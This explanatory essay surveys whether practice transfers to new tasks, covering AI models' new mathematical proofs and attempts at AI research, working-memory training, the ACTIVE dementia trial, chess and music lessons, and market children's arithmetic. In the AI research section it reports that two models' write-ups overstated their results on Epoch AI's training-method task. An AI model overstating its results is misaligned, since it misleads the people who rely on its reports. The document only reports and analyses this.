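The proofs of the new theorems are far from the training data, which is enough to refute the simple view. GPT-4 failed to decode a cipher with a shift of 2, even though many web pages describe the method. Three years later, models were finding proofs that did not appear in any existing text.

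The evidence on whether the methods are new is mixed. In August, Claude improved a result about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, the points where the function equals zero. According to the Riemann hypothesis, a certain class of these zeros all lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) attributes the advance to combining a recent series of papers by four mathematicians with one that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. The same month, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote in *The End of Mathematics* (2026) that some AI results have a "last mile" flavour, because they finish a problem after deep recent work by other people. He also noted that three groups had produced very similar proofs of one conjecture almost simultaneously. This is what one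 would expect if the existing literature had brought the proof within reach, although people make simultaneous discoveries too.

A well-documented method may have no obvious connection to a problem it can help solve. Mathematician Roman Sauer's favourite trick is to replace a geometric space with an object from a different branch of mathematics. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer reports finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart", and calls both solutions deeply creative. The model could have read about the trick in Sauer's papers, but it still had to recognise that the trick would work on those two problems.

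Other proofs depart further from earlier work. One is about whether any algorithm can always tell if an equation such as *y*² = *x*³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. To extend that result to fractions, they looked for a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues report that the model's proof does not use such a formula.

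The proof that VP differs from VNP, which Anthropic and OpenAI each released in November, may be a stronger example. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For both, one picks a number from each row without using any column twice, multiplies the numbers, and adds up the products for every possible way of picking. The only difference is that some of the products in the determinant have a minus sign (Naru News, *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?*, 2026). There is a fast way to calculate the determinant, but the proof shows that additions and multiplications alone give no fast way to calculate the permanent. In a Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, said that the advance went far beyond mathematicians' previous techniques. Varun Kanade of Oxford added that the more famous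 question of whether P equals NP would still need new methods.

These are early impressions, some written within a day or two of a release, and nobody has measured how far the methods are from earlier work. Aaronson (2026) expects in *The Mathocalypse* that mathematicians who understood the "clever new ideas" in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them. If he is right, later papers should start to borrow those ideas. On present evidence, many of the proofs recombine known methods, sometimes from distant fields, and a few seem to contain new ones.

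All of these results are in subjects that training data covers well, since number theory, geometry and the study of operators have textbooks, decades of papers and large libraries of Lean code. People had also already posed the problems and defined the terms used in them. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis judges that the real innovation of an unpublished paper was its language, "especially Definitions 2.4 and 9.3", and not its main theorem. To test models on a subject far from their training data, someone could define a new kind of mathematical object, give a model a few pages about it and ask for theorems. The closest comparison so far is the new programming languages, where models did badly until they had a manual and could run their code.

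### Why large searches pay off in mathematics

Suppose a model has a 1 in 200 chance of finding a proof on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 600 attempts succeeds is 1 − (199/200)⁶⁰⁰, or about 95%. That helps only if there is a reliable way to pick out the correct proof from hundreds of failures. Without one, an attempt chosen at random would still be correct only 1 time in 200.

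Claude's work on the zeta function began when an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician asked it to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas all failed, and the employee told it to keep going. Over the next day and a half, it coordinated about 60 subagents, other instances of the model working on parts of the task. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 tried and failed to find new ones, and 13 checked the arguments. They also tested their claims thousands of times against known zeros of the function.

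Automatic checking also helps during reinforcement learning, because a program can score formal proofs as it scores code. The new theorems are therefore evidence about a subject with unusually dense data and unusually good feedback, and we can't tell from them which matters more.

### Inventing a training method

Research on AI itself has plenty of published text, but the feedback is worse. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI models. A person had recently invented a good one that neither model had seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models that had already seen the human method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

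The contrast with mathematics is smaller than it looks. Internal research models produced the proofs of VP ≠ VNP and the invariant subspace counterexample, while Epoch AI tested models that were already public. The theorems are also the successes from a much larger number of attempts, whereas Epoch AI chose one task in advance and reported the result. If a company gave a model 4,000 open questions about training methods and published only the best 9% of its answers, the results might look impressive too.

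Models could score low on this test and still contribute a lot to AI research. The evaluator METR estimated in early November that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR thought AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the increase. Models could speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people choose which ideas to pursue.

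### Thin data, slow feedback or weak judgement

One possible explanation for the poor results is a lack of relevant training data. There are many papers on machine learning, but there may be little text that shows how a researcher gets from a vague idea to a training method that works. The two newer models had been exposed to the answer in some form and still fell short, which suggests that a lack of data isn't the whole explanation. This is only moderate evidence, because knowing that a method exists is different from having seen many worked examples of it.

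Feedback on training methods is slow and costly. A researcher has to train a model to test a method, and a small gain may be luck. A budget that covers hundreds of attempts at a proof may cover only a few dozen training runs. If each attempt has a 1 in 200 chance of success, 30 attempts have a 14% chance of at least one success, compared with 95% for 600 attempts.

Or the models may have poor research judgement, and so choose unpromising experiments and misread the results. The overstated write-ups fit this explanation best, because the models already had their results when they wrote them, and faster experiments would not have made the write-ups more accurate.

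November tests by the evaluator METR help separate these explanations. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure was about one hour in March 2025. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

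METR also set tasks that are hard to score. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people (Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026)). Poor judgement is a more natural explanation for the philosophy result than a lack of written material or the need for slow experiments. People have written about philosophy for more than two thousand years, and grading an argument doesn't require an experiment of that kind.

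However, poor judgement may come from a lack of feedback during training, because developers have no quick way to grade decisions such as which research direction to pursue. If that is the cause, models should improve at these tasks as developers find better ways to grade them. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were already improving on the hard-to-score tasks, but this does not show why.

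To separate slow feedback from weak judgement more directly, researchers could repeat Epoch AI's test with models so small that each training run takes seconds, which would allow thousands of attempts on the same budget. If slow feedback is the main obstacle, the results should come much closer to those of the human method. If weak judgement is, the model doing the research would waste many of the extra runs on poor ideas, and would do better when a person chose the experiments.

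## Memory practice in people

Most of the tests on ciphers, chess boards and programming languages concern the distance claim. Psychologists have often tested the transfer claim on people. They have favoured memory because people use it in almost every mental task, so if practice could enlarge memory in general, the benefits should spread widely.

### A student who remembered 79 digits

In a digit-span test, a researcher reads out random digits, usually one per second, and the participant repeats them in order. Most people manage about seven. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon reported that a student raised his span from 7 digits to 79 with more than 230 hours of practice. The student was Steve Faloon, the third author. Ericsson later described him in the Nautilus article *Not All Practice Makes Perfect* as a thoroughly typical undergraduate.

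*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives a fuller account. For four days Faloon repeated the digits to himself, as most people do, and on the fourth he told the researchers he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and he mentioned for the first time that he was hearing some of the digits as running times. Faloon, a good long-distance runner, remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. This turned four digits into one familiar item, much as a chess master remembers several pieces as one chunk.

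Some groups of digits can't be running times, so Faloon later used ages and dates too. He remembered 896 as 89.6 years, the age of a very old man, and 1943 as a date near the end of the Second World War. After six months he had a code for 95% of the digits he heard.

To test whether the codes explained his success, Chase and Ericsson spent one session, before he had started using ages, reading him digits that he couldn't turn into running times. On the first lists of that session, his span fell almost to where it had been when he began practising. Over the whole session it was only about 20% below normal, because he found workarounds, such as turning 564 into a time of 6:04 and remembering that he had changed it. A few days later they read him only digits that made good running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.

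After Faloon had practiced for three months, the researchers tested him on consonants instead of digits. He could repeat about six, which is ordinary. As a runner, he could read 3492 as a running time, but he had no similar meanings to attach to a string of letters such as RQBX.

His short-term memory does not seem to have grown. He never coded more than five digits as a single item, and he could rarely keep more than three or four items in order without arranging them into larger groups. When he had to recite the alphabet rapidly for 20 seconds before recalling a list, he forgot little except the last few digits, so he must already have moved the rest into long-term memory.

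Faloon's skill with digits did not transfer to letters, although repeating digits and repeating letters look like nearly the same task and anyone who thought of both as "memory" would have expected it to. The common-elements theory explains this better because the researchers had identified the crucial element, the running times, and confirmed its role by removing it. Faloon could perhaps have learned to remember long strings of letters too, but he would have needed a new set of codes. Chase and Ericsson (1982), in *Skill and Working Memory*, trained a second person to use Faloon's system, and that person reached 68 digits.

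### Working memory and the n-back task

Faloon improved by finding a clever way to use the memory he had, but later researchers hoped to enlarge the capacity itself. Working memory is the ability to hold a small amount of information in mind while using it, as in mental arithmetic. People with good working memory tend to have high fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* (Hagemann, Ihmels and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of 86 samples in which the average correlation between working memory and intelligence was 0.48. If working memory contributes to intelligence, training it might make people more intelligent.

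The usual training exercise is the n-back task. The participant sees or hears a series of items and responds whenever the current one matches the one *n* places earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters K, R, K, T, R, the participant should respond to the second K but not to the second R, because the first R came three places earlier. The exercise gets harder as people improve. In *Adaptive working memory training does not produce transfer effects in cognition* (Ripp, Emch and colleagues, 2022), *n* went up when a participant got more than 90% of a block right and down when they got less than 80%.

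In a 2008 study by Jaeggi and colleagues, participants practiced a dual n-back task, which involves following two series at once, for about 25 minutes a day over 8 to 19 days. They improved more than untrained people on a test of fluid intelligence, and those who trained for longer gained more. The researchers concluded that people could raise their fluid intelligence "without practicing the testing tasks themselves". This would be far transfer from at most about eight hours of practice.

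According to Hagemann and colleagues, the training improved digit span but not reading span, another standard test of working memory. If training had raised intelligence by enlarging working memory, it should have improved both.

### Why the comparison group matters

The untrained people in the 2008 experiment were a passive control group, meaning they took the tests twice with no training in between. Such a group shows how much people improve just from having seen a test before. But people who train for weeks also expect to improve, and may try harder on the second test. An active control group spends the same amount of time on another engaging activity, so that its members have similar expectations.

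Suppose trainees gain six points on an intelligence test. Three come from having taken it before, two from trying harder and one from the training. A passive control group gains three points, so the training appears to add three. An active control group gains five, which leaves the one point that the training added.

Researchers usually report such differences in standard deviations (SD), dividing the gap between the groups by the spread of individual scores. This lets them combine studies that used different tests. Intelligence tests typically have an SD of 15 points, so in this example the passive comparison would give an effect of 0.2 SD and the active one 0.07 SD.

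Sala and Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, found a similar pattern when they combined experiments on working-memory training in children and young adolescents:

| What the tests measured | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Other memory tasks | 0.46 SD | 0.44 SD |
| Far transfer, such as intelligence and school subjects | 0.18 SD | 0.05 SD |

The effect on other memory tasks was about the same with either type of control group, so expectations probably explain very little of it. The far-transfer effect mostly disappeared with active controls, and the remaining 0.05 SD was small enough to be chance. However, the two columns come from different studies, and those with active controls may have been more carefully run in other ways too.

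A single experiment with both kinds of control group avoids this problem. Hagemann and colleagues describe two such experiments that tried to repeat the 2008 result. In the first, people who trained for 20 days improved by 44% on the n-back but gained no advantage on a different working-memory test or on fluid intelligence. In the second, the active control group practised searching for objects on a screen. After 20 sessions, the n-back group's scores had fallen slightly on six of eight tests of fluid intelligence. Neither experiment found a reliable advantage even over passive controls, so expectation may not fully explain the original result, and some of it may have been luck.

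The trial by Ripp and colleagues was even less encouraging. They trained adults aged 50 to 64 for eight weeks, while a control group did very easy versions of the same exercises. The trained group gained no advantage on any other test, including other memory tests, and brain scans showed no changes that the researchers could attribute to the training. With only 55 participants, though, the trial could easily have missed an effect of 0.2 SD.

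### How quickly the benefit falls away

The benefit of working-memory training shrinks as the test becomes less like the training. Hagemann and colleagues cite an analysis of 87 studies in which the effect was about 0.8 SD on tasks almost identical to the trained one and 0.3 SD on other working-memory tasks. It averaged less than 0.1 SD on reading comprehension, arithmetic and other abilities related to intelligence.

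*Examining Working Memory Training for Healthy Adults* (Syed, Lum and colleagues, 2024) is a second-order meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier meta-analyses. Across six of them, training raised adults' working memory by an average of 0.335 SD. The training included exercise, mindfulness and video games as well as memory exercises. The average measures gains in working memory itself, so it isn't evidence of far transfer. Syed and colleagues also cite an analysis of 33 trials in which n-back training had a medium-sized effect on untrained versions of the n-back but a very small one on fluid intelligence.

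Gobet and Sala argue in *Cognitive Training* (2022) that the question of far transfer is settled. They draw on their own second-order meta-analysis, which covered 21,968 participants in studies of working-memory training, video games, music, chess and games that involve physical exercise. The average far-transfer effect was 0.12 SD before any corrections. It was 0.00 when they kept only studies with active controls and corrected for publication bias (the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones).

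Gobet and Sala also checked whether some kinds of training work and others don't. Even if every kind had the same true effect, the averages would differ by chance because each study tests different people. They calculated that, before the corrections, chance alone should give the averages a variance of about 0.0024. The actual variance was 0.0013, so there was no sign of real differences between the kinds.

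Sala and Gobet cite a review of commercial brain-training games that found similar results. Players get better at the games and sometimes at very similar tasks, but the well-designed studies show no far transfer. Sala and Gobet also describe an experiment with four action video games that made different demands on attention and speed. Players improved only in the abilities their own game exercised.

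### Objections to the averages

Many researchers in the field disagree with this reading. In 2019 Green and colleagues, a group of 48, published recommendations for designing and interpreting training studies. They wanted larger studies, better control of expectations, and a clear distinction between trials that test how a training method works and trials that test whether it helps in practice. They also argued that "brain training" is too broad a category to be useful. Programmes differ, and each should have its own pattern of effects, so an average over all of them could hide one that works.

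Gobet and Sala reply that the programmes' results vary no more than chance would predict. This is a good answer for the kinds of training they analysed, although some of the corrected figures rest on very few samples (four for video games in older adults). An untested programme could still work better, but anyone who believes they have one would need to show its benefit against an active control group.

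Another objection is that active controls make no real difference. In a separate review of cognitive training, Au and colleagues found similar results in studies with active and passive control groups. Gobet and Sala respond that this review mixed near and far transfer. In the figures for children, the type of control group barely affects near transfer, so including near-transfer results would dilute any difference in far transfer.

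Researchers also disagree about what counts as an active control group. One laboratory in Padua has repeatedly reported medium to large benefits from its memory training in older adults, including far transfer. Gobet and Sala point out that its control participants often just filled in questionnaires about their lives, which was unlikely to make them expect their thinking to improve. When another team gave the control group a demanding visual search task, the same training had a small effect on similar tasks and none on distant ones.

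Some researchers argue that the average hides differences between people. People who improve most on the n-back also tend to improve most on reasoning tests, which might mean that training works for some people. But the two gains could go together for other reasons. Someone who slept badly before the first session and well before the last would improve at both, even if the training did nothing. To show that training caused the gains, researchers would need to find larger gains in the trained group than in a control group.

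Gobet and Sala add that if the average effect is zero and some people truly benefit, the training must be harming others, which is hard to believe. That is correct if the average is exactly zero, but nobody has measured it that precisely. If one child in ten gained half a standard deviation and the rest gained nothing, the average would be 0.05 SD, the same as for children compared with active controls. So a small group of people may still benefit, though the correlation between gains is not good evidence that they do.

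### The ACTIVE trial

The ACTIVE trial (Advanced Cognitive Training for Independent and Vital Elderly), the largest experiment in the field, enrolled 2,802 Americans aged 65 and over in 1998 and 1999. Researchers randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to a control group that had no training or contact. Training took up to ten sessions of 60 to 75 minutes. Among people who completed at least eight, researchers randomly chose some for booster sessions about one and three years later.

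NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) describes the speed exercise. An object appears briefly in the middle of a screen, and the participant has to identify it while noticing a second object near the edge. The display times get shorter as the participant improves.

In *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026) cite earlier results showing that, right after training, 87% of the speed group, 74% of the reasoning group and 26% of the memory group had reliably improved at the skill they practised. The speed and reasoning groups still had an advantage in their own skill ten years later. An earlier analysis linked speed training to a 29% lower risk of dementia after ten years, but the psychiatrist Sujoy Mukerjee objected in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to brain training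 for dementia* that nobody had robustly confirmed the diagnoses.

Coe and colleagues therefore looked for dementia diagnoses in 20 years of insurance records from Medicare, the US health programme for older people. They could follow 2,021 of the participants. In the control group, 48.7% received a diagnosis, compared with 43.6% to 44.8% in the three training groups. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the rate of new diagnoses in each training group with that in the control group. A ratio of 0.75 means the rate was 25% lower. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and a range that includes 1 is compatible with no effect.

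| Training | Everyone assigned to it | With boosters | Without boosters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.87 (0.72–1.05) | 0.75 (0.59–0.95) | 1.01 (0.81–1.27) |
| Memory | 0.85 (0.70–1.02) | 0.86 (0.68–1.07) | 0.84 (0.66–1.06) |
| Reasoning | 0.88 (0.73–1.07) | 0.83 (0.66–1.04) | 0.96 (0.76–1.21) |

The headlines were based on the result for speed training with boosters, the only one whose range excludes 1. The statistician Baptiste Leurent argued in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia* that this comparison is unfair because the booster results leave out people who dropped out of training early, who may have been less healthy, while the control group includes everyone. The trial's data support this concern. Among people who completed fewer than eight sessions, 51.9% later received a dementia diagnosis, compared with 43.4% of those who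 completed at least eight.

Leurent also objected that the researchers made six such comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The result for speed with boosters has a p-value of about 0.02, and the simplest correction for six comparisons would require one below 0.0083. The registered analysis plan also did not mention boosters, though Coe and colleagues say this was an oversight and that boosters were part of the trial's design from the start.

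A better test compares only people in the speed group who were eligible for boosters, because boosters were assigned at random among them. Those who got boosters had a hazard ratio of 0.81 compared with those who did not, with a range of 0.66 to 1.00. This result is suggestive but borderline. Independent researchers should try to replicate it, especially because one of the study's authors owns stock in Posit Science, the company that sells the speed training.

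The memory and reasoning groups can also serve as active controls for the speed group, since they attended as many sessions and had reason to expect a benefit. The three hazard ratios are almost the same when everyone assigned to each kind of training is included. So even if the training reduced diagnoses, there is little sign that practising speed in particular was responsible.

### Whether fewer diagnoses would be far transfer

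A lower risk of dementia after speed training is not in itself far transfer, because avoiding a diagnosis is not a task. The training might protect the brain without improving any skill beyond the one practised, just as running can lower a person's risk of a heart attack without improving their other skills.

Alternatively, trained people may develop the disease at the same rate as untrained people but cope with it better, so that they or their families notice the symptoms later. This would involve far transfer if practice at spotting objects had made people better at remembering appointments or managing money. Insurance records can't separate these explanations, so researchers would need to test those abilities directly over the years and look for physical signs of disease.

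The trial's results on everyday life are more relevant to transfer. Ten years after training, participants reported less difficulty with daily activities than the control group did. But these were self-reports, and the control group had been given no reason to expect an improvement. Car accidents are a more objective measure. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels*, which makes a favourable case for speed training, cites a 48% reduction in at-fault collisions. If that result holds up, it would be valuable, but it may not be very far transfer. A driver who watches the car ahead while noticing a cyclist at the edge of view is doing much the same thing as someone practising the speed exercise.

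## Chess lessons, music lessons, market work and school mathematics

Millions of children learn chess or a musical instrument, and many of their parents and teachers hope the lessons will also help with schoolwork. Researchers usually test for gains in mathematics, because chess and music both seem mathematical. Transfer to school mathematics seems more likely for children who sell vegetables, because they do a lot of arithmetic at work.

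### Why chess players score higher on tests

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, according to one analysis that Sala and Gobet summarise. Stronger players also tend to score higher than weaker ones, and musicians show a similar pattern. These differences have encouraged the belief that chess and music make people cleverer.

The same gap would appear if cleverer people were more likely to take up chess. Suppose half the children in a town average 110 on an intelligence test and the other half average 90. If 40% of the higher-scoring half and 10% of the lower-scoring half learn chess, the players will average 106 and the other children 98. They differ by about half a standard deviation, although chess has not changed anyone's score. Children who find the game easy are also more likely to keep playing, which could explain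 why stronger players score higher than weaker ones.

Comparing twins removes much of this selection, because twins usually share a home and many of their genes. *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children* (Sala and Gobet, 2020) cites a study that compared twins who had trained in music with their untrained co-twins. The trained twins did not have higher IQs.

### Average effects of chess and music lessons

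Experiments provide more direct evidence, because researchers can teach chess to children who did not choose it. In the experiments that Sala and Gobet combined, children who had chess lessons outscored comparison groups by an average of 0.38 SD in mathematics and 0.25 SD in literacy. The mathematics gain would lift an average pupil above about 65% of their classmates.

Only one of those experiments had an active control group, and its effect was 0.10 SD. That experiment tested spatial and perceptual skills instead of mathematics, as Sala and Gobet (2017) note in *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* The figure of 0.38 SD therefore comes entirely from studies that can't separate the effect of chess from the excitement of doing something new.

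Longer chess courses had larger effects. *The Effects of Chess Instruction on Pupils' Cognitive and Academic Skills* (Sala, Foley and Gobet, 2017) estimates that children need at least 25 to 30 hours to benefit meaningfully. A real effect of chess would produce this pattern, but so might schools' enthusiasm, since schools that offer 30 hours of chess are probably keener on it than those that offer ten.

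Researchers have tested music lessons against active controls much more often. In the 2017 analysis, the average effect of music was 0.25 SD against passive controls and 0.03 SD against active ones. These averages pool every outcome, from memory to reading. The effect on mathematics alone was 0.17 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.36, so the true effect could be zero.

The 2020 analysis covered 54 studies and 6,984 children, more than twice as many as before. Its results were similar, with an effect of 0.23 SD without active controls and 0.06 SD with them. Among studies without active controls, excluding a few extreme results, the effect was 0.25 SD where researchers had not assigned children at random and 0.06 SD where they had. Selection may therefore explain part of the apparent benefit in the experiments too. For example, a class that gets music lessons because its teacher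 asked for them may already differ from other classes.

Another analysis, by Cooper, was more favourable. It found an effect of 0.21 SD on cognitive tests, even against active controls. Cooper left out school subjects, but this probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because Sala and Gobet found no difference in effect between cognitive tests and school subjects. Sala and Gobet's estimate deserves more weight because it draws on 54 studies, compared with Cooper's 21. It also includes the two largest randomised trials of music lessons, neither of which found any benefit.

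### Chess compared with other games

Sala and Gobet ran two experiments in Italian primary schools to fill the gap in the chess research by comparing chess with other board games. In the first, 53 children had 25 hours of chess lessons, 82 had 25 hours of checkers (draughts), and 98 had only their normal lessons. Instructors from the national chess and checkers federations taught the games. The children then took a test of six mathematical problems from an international survey.

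After adjustment for age and earlier scores, the chess group averaged 1.64 correct answers, the checkers group 1.75 and the group with no games 1.83. Differences this small could easily arise by chance. With groups of this size, chance could easily shift the comparison by a third of a standard deviation in either direction, so the experiment is evidence against a benefit as large as 0.38 SD but could have missed a small one. The researchers also did not assign the classes at random.

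The second experiment did assign classes at random, but it had only three, with 52 children in all. One class had 15 hours of chess, another had 15 hours of the board game Go with the same instructor, and the third had no games. The adjusted averages were 2.30 for chess, 1.63 for Go and 2.60 for no games. With one class per condition, anything that happened to a single class, such as a change of teacher, could have produced differences like these.

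The games also replaced some of the children's mathematics and science lessons, so this experiment tested whether chess was better than those lessons. Chess does not seem to have been better.

### The English school trial

The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that pays for research on teaching, funded a much larger trial in England. In *Chess in Schools*, Jerrim, Macmillan and colleagues (2016) followed 4,009 pupils aged nine and ten in 100 schools and decided at random who would have chess lessons. Experienced players from the charity Chess in Schools and Communities taught 30 hours of chess during the school day, usually in place of subjects such as music or physical education. The comparison group carried on as normal.

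A year after the lessons ended, the pupils took their national examinations at the end of primary school. Their results showed no sign that chess had improved their mathematics, reading or science. Pupils eligible for free school meals, who come from poorer families, did not benefit either. Yet half of the children said they had liked the lessons a lot. Their teachers were very positive about the effect on pupils' skills, so a survey of teachers would have made the programme look like a success.

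Sala and colleagues doubt that this result settles the question, because the trial had no active control group, many pupils may have scored too near the maximum on the examination to show improvement, and a year's delay could have hidden a short-term benefit. One of them, John Foley, was affiliated with the charity that had taught the lessons, although that doesn't make their objections wrong.

The lack of an active control group matters little here. Without one, excitement and expectation should have made chess look more effective than it was, but it still showed no benefit.

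The objection about high scores is only partly right. About half the pupils scored above 75%, but the average was 70% and the standard deviation was 20 percentage points. A benefit of 0.38 SD would therefore have been less than 8 points, and most pupils scored low enough to gain that much.

The delay before testing is the strongest of the three objections. Nobody tested the pupils when the lessons ended, so chess may have helped for a few months. If it had strengthened their general ability to concentrate or solve problems, as its supporters suggest, some of the benefit should have lasted. A gain that disappeared before the examinations would also be of little use to a school that gave up 30 hours for chess.

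### Arithmetic in the market and at school

Chess involves little mathematics, so perhaps it is unsurprising that it doesn't help. Market work involves more mathematics. In *Children’s arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) compared 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, many of whom also went to school, with 471 pupils from nearby schools who had no experience of selling.

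Researchers posing as customers bought unusual quantities of two goods, so the children couldn't rely on memorised prices. For example, a customer might buy 800 g of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kg of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and pay with a 200-rupee note. The child would have to work out that the total was 37 rupees and the change 163. In Kolkata, at least 95% of the children got each sale right by their second try, and most did the calculations in their heads. On written school exercises, only 54% of these children could subtract one two-digit number from another, and 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit.

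The table compares working children and schoolchildren in Delhi. The schoolchildren made their sales in a pretend classroom market, with plastic goods and money.

| Task | Working children | Schoolchildren |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real or pretend | 96–99% | 51–69% |
| Written subtraction | 51% | 76% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| Imaginary sales, pen and paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Market word problem, no pen and paper | 36% | 1% |

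The word problem came from a later round of the study, with different children. In it, a boy takes 200 rupees to the market and buys 450 g of peas at 100 rupees a kilogram and 200 g of tomatoes at 90 rupees a kilogram. The peas cost 45 rupees and the tomatoes 18, which leaves him 137. Both groups should have found something familiar in the problem, since pupils meet word problems at school and market children do sums like this at work.

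With pen and paper, the schoolchildren did better than the working children on imaginary sales. The schoolchildren evidently understood prices and weights but lacked a fast way to calculate. Many would work out 24 × 8 by adding eight 24s, or make tally marks and count them. The working children often broke a hard calculation into easier ones, for instance by working out 11 × 43 as 10 × 43 plus 43.

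The figures for division probably exaggerate the working children's difficulty with school mathematics. A sale requires multiplication, addition and subtraction, but rarely long division, so the children may never have learned division well anywhere. The marking of sales in Delhi was also generous, since it allowed for shopkeepers' habit of rounding prices to the nearest five rupees.

Subtraction is a fairer comparison because sellers subtract whenever they give change. Only 43% of the Kolkata children could solve subtraction problems that the researchers read aloud, even with two attempts, so difficulty reading written sums was not the main obstacle.

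### Why market skill didn't help with school sums

The working children seem to have changed their method when a question looked like schoolwork. In Delhi, 4% used pen and paper for an imaginary sale of their own goods. The share rose to 29% when the sale involved two goods, to 41% when the goods also came in unfamiliar units, and to 58% when the problem was given as bare numbers. Banerjee and colleagues think the children were dropping a method that worked and using written procedures they had never mastered.

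A concrete setting did not help much by itself. Working children correctly answered 72% of addition and multiplication problems about everyday things, compared with 64% when the same numbers stood alone. Schoolchildren did slightly worse on the everyday problems, at 73% compared with 78%.

The researchers also tested whether nerves or lack of motivation explained the results. Paying working children for correct answers did not improve their scores. Encouraging them, or starting with market problems to put them at ease, seemed to lower their stress but did not make them better at subtraction. Offering gifts did not help the schoolchildren either.

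Nobody assigned these children to markets or schools at random, and the schoolchildren in the first Delhi comparison were about a year ahead in their education. The differences between the groups therefore can't show what market work or schooling does to a child. But selection doesn't explain why the same child could subtract when giving change and not when given a sum. Among the working children, those still at school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the market word problem.

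### The fortress and the tumour

People can also fail to use an idea they learned only minutes earlier. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a puzzle about a doctor treating a stomach tumour. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path, while a weak ray would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

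Before the puzzle, some participants read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Many roads lead to the fortress, but all of them have mines that explode if a large force passes. The general splits the army into small groups, which take different roads and arrive together. The tumour corresponds to the fortress and the weak rays to the small groups.

According to the textbook chapter *Problem-Solving by Analogy*, about 10% of people solved the puzzle unaided and 30% after reading the story. When the researchers told people that the story might help, 75% to 92% solved it. The hint did not contain the solution, so most of these people must already have had the information they needed but not thought to use it.

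A recent replication found a smaller effect. In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, Hashemi and Tubau (2025) had students read the fortress story, summarise it, spend five minutes on something else and then attempt the puzzle. Of the 64 students who read the standard story, three solved the puzzle without a hint and another 20 solved it after a hint.

The hint came with a second attempt, so some of the 20 may have needed only more time. But another 64 students read a version of the story without the two sentences describing the fortress in the middle of the territory and the roads around it. They had a second attempt too, and only nine succeeded after the hint. So what students remembered of the story seems to have mattered.

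Nearly two-thirds of the students with the standard story failed even after the hint, although 92% of them had summarised the story correctly. Solvers who know that an idea is relevant still have to fit it to the new problem. Gick and Holyoak point out that the story and the puzzle don't match perfectly. For example, the story mentions many roads, but the puzzle never mentions that rays can enter the body from many directions.

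Some ways of studying the story make people more likely to use it unprompted. In a second experiment by Hashemi and Tubau, 16% of students who drew the standard story solved the puzzle without a hint, compared with 5% of those who had written a summary. In a third experiment, inventing a similar problem also helped students. People also do better after reading two stories that share the principle but differ on the surface, such as one about the general and one about a fire chief. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning Depends on One's Learning Strategy* attributes this to comparing the stories, which lets people see what they have in common.

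### Three causes of failed transfer

These experiments suggest three different reasons why practice at one task may not improve another:

- **Nothing useful is shared.** Steve Faloon's running times helped him remember digits but gave him no way to group letters. A hint would not have changed that.
- **Something is shared but goes unnoticed.** Many readers of the fortress story could solve the tumour puzzle once they knew the story was relevant.
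- **Something is shared but tied to one format.** The market children could subtract when giving change, but had trouble with the same operation as a school exercise.

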